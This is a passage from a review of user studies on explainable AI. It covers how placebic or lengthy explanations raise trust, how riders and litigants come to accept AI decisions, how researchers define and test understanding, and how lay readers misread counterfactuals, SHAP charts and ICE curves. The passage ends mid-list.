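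The content of an explanation can also matter a great deal. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. So an explanation can do harm if it visibly clashes with how people would reason, while an empty one gives them nothing to object to.

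Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones, not just with no explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or merely to getting one. This is a good standard for judging the rest of the evidence on acceptance, but most of that evidence doesn't meet it.

### Length and attention

Language models can easily produce fluent explanations of any length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how length affects readers' confidence. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or general trivia. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64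 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and others with only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no explanation, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the chance that a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

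Both scores are low partly because the researchers had the model express high, medium or low confidence regardless of its internal confidence, so the wording was often misleading. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably better. A short, accurate statement of uncertainty therefore seems to help readers more than a longer explanation does.

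The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated. They answered only 50 to 63 per cent of the selected questions correctly. Current models make fewer mistakes, so unearned confidence would mislead readers less often, but there's no obvious reason to think readers have become less impressed by length.

One possible reason is that people notice how much explanation there is without studying it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident. They had 283 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or feature importance shown as highlighting in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

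In the later part of the study, the researchers hid a test in one explanation, which told participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who saw it, 87 per cent didn't. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that people were not taking the task seriously, but those who decided quickly were no less accurate than the rest. The hidden test was also on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and some people may have read the instruction but been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong. Across the study, participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Skipping an explanation for something you already believe is a reasonable way to save time, but a faulty explanation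 for a correct-looking result may then go unnoticed.

When the AI disagreed with them, people had more reason to read. The table shows how often those who saw the text then switched to the AI's answer:

| Participants | AI right, first choice wrong | AI wrong, first choice right |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The text was very persuasive to people without AI experience, almost equally so whether the AI was right or wrong. The bar chart and highlighting contained the same information but misled this group less often. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns only after collecting the data, so another experiment would have to confirm them. But the patterns are troubling for the argument from readability, because prose explanations are supposed to help inexperienced readers.

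### Accepting a decision

In all these experiments, participants judged results that had no consequences for them. People who are on the receiving end of a decision may react differently. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, ran an experiment with 1,107 gig workers, who were riders for a large food delivery platform in China. In the scenario, as the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo describes it, an AI system fined a rider for a late delivery. The explanations varied in two ways:

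- A factual explanation gave the reason for the fine, and a counterfactual one described how the rider could have avoided it, for example by accepting only orders that they could deliver on time.
- A global explanation gave the general rule about late deliveries, and a local one gave details of this delivery, such as a delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Riders were more willing to accept the decision after a counterfactual explanation than after a factual one, and after a local explanation than after a global one. But combining counterfactual and local explanations reduced the benefit, and a follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed this. Yang and colleagues think the combination gave riders too much to process.

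*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' own summary from the Journal of Management Studies, illustrates overload with two messages to a rider called Alex. The overwhelming one attributes a lower rating to "latency in the downtown zone" and an acceptance rate that "deviated from the optimal algorithm". The better one advises Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The example isn't very good, because the first message contains no counterfactual and its main problem is jargon. The second is both personal and about what to change, much like the combination that did worse in the experiment. It is also possible that riders weren't overloaded, but felt told off when they heard exactly how late they were and what they should have done.

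The finding matters because counterfactual explanations in XAI are usually local as well. "With an income of 68,000, you would have qualified" is both counterfactual and local. Alex's message also shows that people can accept an explanation without understanding the system behind it. Alex could happily follow the advice without learning anything about how the platform calculates ratings.

Patients also seem to like counterfactual explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study of diagnosis in which physicians and people standing in for patients rated different explanations. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones.

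For her doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, Marharyta Domnich had more than 200 people rate counterfactual and other AI explanations on qualities such as completeness, fairness and complexity. Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reported in *Doktoritöö* that the most important qualities were whether an explanation seemed realistic and whether it inspired trust. People with a background in medicine or technology often wanted more detail, while ordinary users tended to value trust and simplicity. Domnich also found that language models such as GPT-4 could predict people's ratings with up to 85 to 90 per cent accuracy. That could make research cheaper, but it would also let developers tune explanations to please lay readers without checking that they were true.

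The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which 859 adults in the UK imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

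The two explanations therefore had nearly the same effect on appeals, although one should be much more useful than the other to someone deciding whether to appeal. Knowing how an AI works in general gives a litigant little idea of whether it made a mistake in their case. A placebic explanation would have been a valuable comparison, because much of the effect may have come from the court's willingness to explain anything at all.

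In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations help people understand how AI works but also signal that the court respects their need to understand the decision.

Acceptance may have value apart from comprehension. In most court cases somebody has to lose, and it is better for that person to feel that the court treated them fairly than to leave angry and bewildered. The delivery riders who accepted the AI's decisions likewise reported better relations with the platform. On this view, giving reasons is partly a courtesy, and has value even if the listener doesn't follow all of them.

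An explanation can make people feel respected, but respect is valuable to them only if it is real. A court that gave empty reasons to discourage appeals would be treating litigants with contempt, even if they felt respected. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which examines several theories of fair procedure, points out that being able to contest a decision helps to correct errors and respects the dignity of the people involved. An explanation that makes people less inclined to appeal could undermine both. Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on whether the people who give up have no case or have a case the court got wrong, and average intentions to appeal don't distinguish between these groups.

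Accepting an explanation does not guarantee understanding it, or vice versa. An applicant might fully understand that the lender counted their postcode against them and still reject this as a reason for refusing anyone a loan. In the nutrition app, eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt they had understood the algorithm, although those explanations contained almost nothing to understand.

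## What counts as understanding a model's result

What a person can do with a result is stronger evidence of understanding than a feeling of understanding, which even the nutrition app's empty explanations produced. An applicant who understands the refusal, for example, should be able to work out whether paying off some debt would have changed the decision.

### Six abilities

XAI researchers have no agreed definition of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves, adopts one from Speith and colleagues: a person understands something about a system if, and only if, they have at least one of several abilities. Speith and colleagues sort these abilities into six groups. For the refused applicant, they might look like this:

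| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing that 41 is their score and that it falls short of 50 |
| Assessing | Noticing that the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened |
| Predicting | Working out that a friend with an income of 70, debt of 20 per cent and one missed payment would score 62 |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would get them the loan, such as cutting debt to 12.5 per cent |
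| Explaining | Telling someone else how income, debt and missed payments combined to give 41 |
| Designing | Specifying a scoring system that meets given standards of accuracy and fairness |

Speith and colleagues draw these abilities as a pyramid with recognising at the bottom, because those nearer the top tend to require more knowledge, though they don't always. An applicant who has paid every bill on time can see that "two missed payments" is wrong without knowing how many points a missed payment takes off the score. A broker who has sent the lender hundreds of applications may predict most of its decisions without knowing any of the weights. Someone with the whole equation can predict every score exactly but may not know whether five points is a reasonable penalty for a missed payment, since that depends on how past borrowers behaved.

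The applicant can use the counterfactual explanation of the loan decision to change the result, but not to predict the result for every combination of income and missed payments. The explanation gives two ways to get the loan, a higher income or no missed payments. It doesn't show that an income of 60,000 with one missed payment would score 51, which is also enough.

The ability that matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who plans to reapply needs to intervene, and someone who suspects a mistake needs to assess. An auditor checking whether the lender treats different groups fairly needs to predict its decisions across many applicants. So Speith and colleagues don't think explanations should always aim for the top of the pyramid.

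However, this definition can be very easy to meet. Recognising counts as an ability, so an applicant who knew only that 41 is less than 50 would already count as understanding something about the result, although that is closer to comprehension than to understanding.

Abilities are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since a person might recite an explanation without grasping it, or grasp the loan equation but get the multiplication wrong. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting isn't really explaining, and that researchers can detect it by asking people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about a range of cases. They claim only to define understanding in a way that researchers can test, not to say what it ultimately is.

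### Testing for understanding

In forward simulation, the researcher describes a new case and asks people to predict the model's output. This is a demanding test if the cases are chosen well, but people can pass it for the wrong reasons. If a lender accepts 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always answers "accepted" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Most people would also expect a lender to refuse an applicant with a low income and six missed payments, whatever explanation they had read. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this problem of prior expectations by writing their rules about aliens. If people have the equation in front of them, the test may mostly measure their arithmetic.

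Researchers can also ask readers how a change would affect the result. If the refused applicant's debt fell from 35 to 20 per cent, the score would rise by six points to 47, and the lender would still refuse the loan. A reader could use common sense to predict that the score would rise, but would need some idea of the weights to predict that it wouldn't rise enough. Questions like this cover only cases similar to one applicant's. In a model where features interact, someone could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about most other applicants.

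Other questions with checkable answers concern the explanation itself, such as which feature lowered the score most. People can often read the answer off the page, so a correct answer shows that they understood the explanation but not necessarily anything more. The choice of question can also determine which format does better in an experiment. A SHAP chart makes the largest contribution obvious, but someone with only the equation can't work it out without the average applicant's figures. For a question about a new applicant's score, the equation is much more useful than the chart.

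The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people to rate their own. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Ordinary language encourages this confusion. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not a lesson on short-range radio. Similarly, a loan applicant might say they understand the lender's scoring system because they know which form to fill in and what score they need.

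### A simple model in plain view

A small model that people can see in full should be the explanation most likely to produce understanding. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how much of their model they could see.

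For the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model that used eight features. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the other had a black box. The fifth group had no model. After practising on ten apartments, everyone with a model went through 12 new ones in three steps:

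1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw what it did predict.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction shows how well that person could simulate the model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did clearly better than the rest, and those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights therefore helped people predict the model's output only when the model was simple enough to use.

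But people who could predict the model's output didn't make better use of it. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by copying its predictions. People who saw the simple model's weights reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they strayed from its predictions just as much.

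The researchers chose the last two apartments to expose a weakness in the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. For the other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one.

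The later experiments checked and tried to explain these results:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 (about 250 per group) | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 (about 150 per group) | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 (about 200 per group) | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
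| 4 | 800 (about 200 per group) | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, but no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also included a different measure of how closely people followed the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes their estimate to $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave no more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box.

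Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that all the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The third experiment fits this explanation, since people had already looked at each apartment and priced it themselves. The fourth does too, although its warning also included an instruction to consider the unusual layout, which is close to telling people to change their estimate.

When the black-box groups guessed what the model would predict for the unusual apartments, they guessed too low, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the strange layout. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, they were worse at predicting but better at assessing, since their guesses were closer to the truth about the apartments.

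The same could happen with the loan equation. An applicant with an income of 200, debt of 40 per cent and 12 missed payments would score 40 + 100 − 16 − 60 = 64, comfortably enough for a loan. A clerk with the equation could check that 64 is correct and move on, while one without it might notice the 12 missed payments and wonder what had gone wrong.

These experiments were large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but the experiments covered only one kind of model and one kind of task. People given the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model didn't use, and they may have thought it too crude to rely on. Still, the results are strong evidence against the assumption that people who can predict a model's output will also know when to rely on it.

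### Explanations that lay readers call clear

Several recent studies have shown lay readers explanations of more complicated models, mostly without testing what the readers could do afterwards. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, recruited 124 people. A Bayesian network is a model that links facts by probabilities, so that learning one fact changes how likely the others are. In one scenario, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs came to about $10,000. These facts raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants saw this prediction first without an explanation, and then with diagrams and text that showed how the evidence led to it.

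Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear and helped them understand. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding, but the study can't establish this because participants rated different statements before and after the explanation. They did take a quiz with checkable answers, but it came before the explanation and covered only the basics of Bayesian networks. About a third couldn't pick out an example of a node, one of the facts the network links. The researchers excluded 25 people who scored below four out of five on the quiz, along with others who rushed or gave poor answers, so the ratings come from the 88 people most likely to follow the explanation.

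The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Some participants couldn't match the text to the diagram, because the text described the changes in probability one step at a time while the diagram often showed only the final values. Others wanted to know how much each fact had contributed. The researchers could have tested whether people understood the network by asking them what would happen to the prediction if the car had no anti-lock brakes.

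*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people in Poland about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. Thirteen were mushroom experts and the rest were students. The participants talked through slides of SHAP charts, rules, counterfactuals and other explanations, and said what they learned from each about distinguishing edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Students without a technical background found the explanations fairly legible but hard to interpret and rather incomprehensible, which supports CUE's distinction between legibility and readability. In every group, most people said these were the most difficult data visualisations they had ever seen.

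The experts rated the explanations as fairly understandable. In the interviews, however, they sometimes skipped a slide's content and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they couldn't read the chart or because they thought its data were useless for identifying a species. Bobek and colleagues conclude that the experts related the charts directly to real mushrooms without trying to find out how the model had reached its results. The experts could assess the data, often harshly, without understanding the model, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

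In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts produced and analysed three kinds of chart. Completion rates ranged from 80 per cent, for SHAP, to 100 per cent. This suggests that the program is usable, but a person can produce a chart and still understand the model behind it poorly. The novices rated the explanations somewhat more favourably than the experts did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were, perhaps because novices don't know what is missing.

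### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of much simpler things than machine learning. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
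3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. The effect has replicated well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with about 600 people.

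One likely reason is that people can name the parts of a system and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. People also find it harder to tell when an explanation is complete than when they have remembered a capital city, and most rarely have to explain a mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI, and that a shallow explanation can pass for a deep one.

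A SHAP chart seems likely to produce this illusion, because it gives each feature a number but hides how the features interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) by having people act as private lenders on a website. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features. Red and blue shading showed how far each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could call up more requests or invent their own to see what the model would predict.

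Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 did so online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant that they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant that they also knew exactly how much each value mattered and how the features might interact. These were the average ratings:

| Time of rating | With a moderator | Online |
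|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had six forward-simulation questions, each with five ranges of risk to choose from, and two questions about which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9, correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. They had learned something about the model, or had sensible expectations about loans, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

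Chromik and colleagues conclude that their participants fell for the illusion of explanatory depth, but only the moderated group lowered their ratings significantly after writing an explanation, as participants did in the original experiments. The online group's ratings fell only after they learned how badly they had done, which shows overconfidence but is hardly surprising. They had also spent less time writing, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9, and may not have tried hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge.

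The online group rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before seeing any explanation, and the explanations raised their ratings by less than half a point. By the end, their ratings were lower than at the start. A researcher who had stopped after the second rating would have reported only that SHAP values increased understanding. Nobody took the test without having seen the explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations improved people's predictions.

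### How often researchers test explanations on people

Many XAI researchers don't measure understanding at all, even with ratings. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people in some way. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.

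The true share of papers with a human test is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having none without reading them. To reach the final stage, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview" in its title or abstract. The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The abstracts of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Chromik and colleagues contain no matching pair of words, so the search would have missed both studies, which had more than 3,900 participants between them. The total of 18,254 also includes papers that use XAI for scientific discovery and may not have needed a test on lay readers.

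Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such searches are imprecise, but point out that even with ten times as many human tests, the share would be only 7 per cent. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. The survey is probably a better guide to research on new methods, but it also found that most were not tested with users.

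Some of the tests they found were poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Others asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Researchers who ran no test often treated natural language or brevity as enough to make a method explainable. Hosea Siu, one of the team, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that these qualities are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the proof is whether someone has used the explanation in a meaningful way.

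*Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines 607 explainable AI papers that include user studies, nearly five times as many as the keyword search found. Most of the studies had serious weaknesses, such as participants and tasks that were little like those in real use, or no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison.

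## What readers infer from what an explanation leaves out

A reader can comprehend a true explanation perfectly and still draw a false conclusion from it. Suppose that the refused applicant receives only half of the counterfactual explanation:

> We refused your loan. With an income of 68,000, you would have qualified.

The applicant may well conclude that income was the main reason for the refusal, even though they lost 7.5 points for missed payments and only 5 for income, compared with the average applicant. The lender could just as truthfully have written "With debt of 12.5 per cent, you would have qualified", although the applicant lost only two points for debt. A counterfactual describes a change that would have been enough to reverse the decision, and a large change in even a minor feature can be enough.

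Readers of the SHAP chart could make a different mistake, which is to think a minus sign means that the applicant's number is too low. It means that the applicant does worse on that feature than the average applicant. Income contributed −5 points, and a higher income would raise the score. Debt contributed −2, but more debt would lower the score further. At 45 per cent instead of 35, the applicant would score 37. Most people know that lenders dislike debt, so they would probably avoid the mistake in this case. They would have less to go on with a feature such as the number of months since the applicant's last credit application.

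The scope of an explanation is the set of questions a reader can correctly answer from it. A narrow scope isn't a fault in itself. A bus timetable leaves out fares, for example, and nobody tries to work them out from the departure times. But people often use an explanation of a model to answer questions it doesn't cover.

### Assumptions about the rest of the model

To act on an explanation, readers usually have to assume something about the parts of the model they can't see. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She decides to earn and save an extra $5,000 a year, which would let her reach that balance by age 34.

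Her plan relies on the counterfactual still holding when she is two years older and earns more. She will probably also assume that a balance above $14,000 would be enough, and perhaps that the bank gives similar applicants similar advice. None of this follows from what the bank told her. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which moving further in the recommended direction gets the applicant refused again. They accept that a bank is unlikely to use such an odd model, but point out that the applicant cannot check.

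The loan equation is more predictable, since any income above 68,000 would also be enough. But 68,000 is only just enough. If the applicant's debt rises from 35 to 36 per cent while they work towards that income, they will score 49.6 and be refused again.

SHAP values can also mislead when features interact. In another of Günther and colleagues' examples, a doctor looks at a model's predictions of heart disease. Age makes a negative contribution for a 43-year-old patient and none for a 53-year-old, so the doctor might expect the model to predict a higher risk if the first patient were older. But for one patient in their data, the predicted risk falls if age alone increases, even though the contribution of age rises with age among similar patients.

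A made-up model with four equally common kinds of patient shows how this can happen. These are its predictions:

| | No chest pain on exercise | Chest pain on exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 80% |
| Older | 60% | 70% |

The average predicted risk is 55 per cent. For a younger patient with chest pain, the SHAP values are −2.5 points for age and +27.5 for pain, giving a predicted risk of 80 per cent. For an older patient with chest pain, they are +2.5 and +12.5, giving 70 per cent. The contribution of age is five points higher for the older patient, but the contribution of pain is 15 points lower, so the predicted risk is ten points lower. A doctor who looked only at the age bars in this accurate chart would wrongly infer that the older patient has the higher predicted risk.

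People can also mistake a fact about a model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, had 93 people advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including a master's degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group was told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The rest were told this too and read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

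People who read the counterfactuals were more inclined than either of the other groups to recommend that Tom do these things in the hope of earning more. Renting a penthouse is much more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one, and the counterfactuals described only what the system would have predicted. People who read them didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. Tešić and Hahn therefore attribute the effect to the counterfactuals sounding causal, though with about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference in how people rated the factors. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker when Tešić and Hahn pointed out that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causes.

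In the loan case, a higher income would change the decision, because the lender uses the model to decide. But the applicant can't infer from this that a higher income would make them more likely to repay.

### Recognising what is missing

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether lay readers know the limits of an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. They showed participants explanations of a model that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease from data such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). The model was a small decision tree for about half of the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, much as the loan equation does, and converts the total into a probability.

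Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, either as the tree or as the equation with a table of its weights
- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual in words.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. In one counterfactual explanation, for example, a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29, and a note described this as the smallest possible change. Participants could therefore reject the statement that the lower BMI alone would have been enough. But they could not tell whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features, so the correct answer to that statement was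 "impossible to infer".

Participants correctly judged 85 per cent of the statements about what a decision surface showed, 68 per cent for feature importance, 53 per cent for counterfactuals and 50 per cent for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what they could not infer, scoring only 39 per cent with counterfactuals and significantly lower with the other three. Guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times.

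Participants who did well on what the explanations contained were not significantly better than the others at recognising what was missing. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it didn't give enough, those who answered incorrectly tended to be the more confident group, though the difference was significant only for feature importance and the model itself, not for the other two explanations. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that these readers were overconfident about things the explanation didn't cover.

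An explanation of a deep network is often only an approximation, so a reader may understand it correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion about the network. The researchers avoided this problem by using small trees or equations, which let them calculate each explanation exactly and check it against the model. Any wrong conclusions therefore came from how readers interpreted accurate explanations.

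Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations that are easier to comprehend are more misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker. The model itself was the hardest to comprehend, yet participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the bar chart or the decision surface. Only the results for the counterfactual were clearly different. The statements also varied between explanations, so some may have been harder. "Most influential" has no single agreed meaning, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The results are much better evidence that comprehending an explanation doesn't prevent people from reading too much into it.

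### How people fill the gaps

Asking people to judge statements as right or wrong doesn't reveal how they arrive at their answers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, who explained their reasoning in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. The participants looked at the case of Alex, who had applied for a higher credit card limit. A small neural network with six features had scored his application 31 out of 100, and he needed 50.

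Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation was enough for all four. The table shows which questions the researchers considered answerable, and how many of the nine participants inferred an answer where there was none to be had:

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
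|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected Alex's score most? | Answerable | 7 inferred it | 9 inferred it |
| Did this feature raise or lower his score? | Answerable | 4 inferred it | 6 inferred it |
| Would a higher value of this feature raise his score? | 4 inferred it | 1 inferred it | Answerable |
| What could he change to score 50? | 3 inferred it | Answerable | Answerable |

Participants mostly read the charts correctly. When the charts didn't contain the answer, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. One participant thought that features with negative contributions must have low values that Alex needed to increase, the same mistake as the one about debt in the loan example. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine tried to rank the features by the size or shape of their ICE curves.

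Ranking features by slope doesn't work even for the loan equation. The slope for income is the same for everyone, even an applicant with an average income, whose SHAP chart would show a contribution of 0 for income. The slope shows how much the score would change if income changed, not how much the applicant's present income matters.

Participants worked out how Alex could reach 50 by adding up the effects from several ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues treat this as a sound inference, which is questionable because adding up the effects is safe only if the features don't interact. Their later experiment avoids the problem by asking about a change to a single feature.

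Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", after leaky abstractions in software, which are simplifications that work well until a programmer needs the details they hide. An ICE curve is adequate for someone who wants to know how a higher income would change the prediction. It is leaky for someone who wants to know whether income mattered most, because they would have to know how the software draws the curve to realise that it doesn't show this. Leakiness depends on both the explanation and the reader's question, so a developer can't remove it just by drawing a better curve.

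Most participants picked one explanation they liked and used it for everything, although the researchers showed them all three together on a dashboard that contained the answer to every question. When another explanation seemed to agree with the one they had picked, they took this as proof that they had been reading the first one correctly. One participant found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it in favour of the ICE curves.

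A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. After reading about feature importance, one participant still thought the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another found it "very confusing" that the ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex. The chatbot had given them correct information but hadn't explained what was wrong with their earlier inferences.

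Nine interviews can show what kinds of mistakes people make, but not how common those mistakes are. The interviewer's questions may also have encouraged guessing, since "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer. But participants in the earlier experiment rarely chose "cannot infer" even though it was an option, so the form of the question probably doesn't fully explain the guessing.

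### Correcting a wrong inference

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that corrects the inference before it answers the question. They borrowed the idea from research on teaching, where texts that state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and supply the right answer work better than the right answer alone. Suppose that the refused applicant is looking at the ICE curve for income and asks whether income was the main reason for the refusal. The system would take four steps:

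1. It identifies what the applicant wants to know, which is how the features rank.
2. It compares this with a stored description of ICE curves, covering their purpose, how the software produces them and what nobody can infer from them.
3. It tells the applicant that the curve can't rank the features, because it shows only how the score would change with income while everything else stayed the same.
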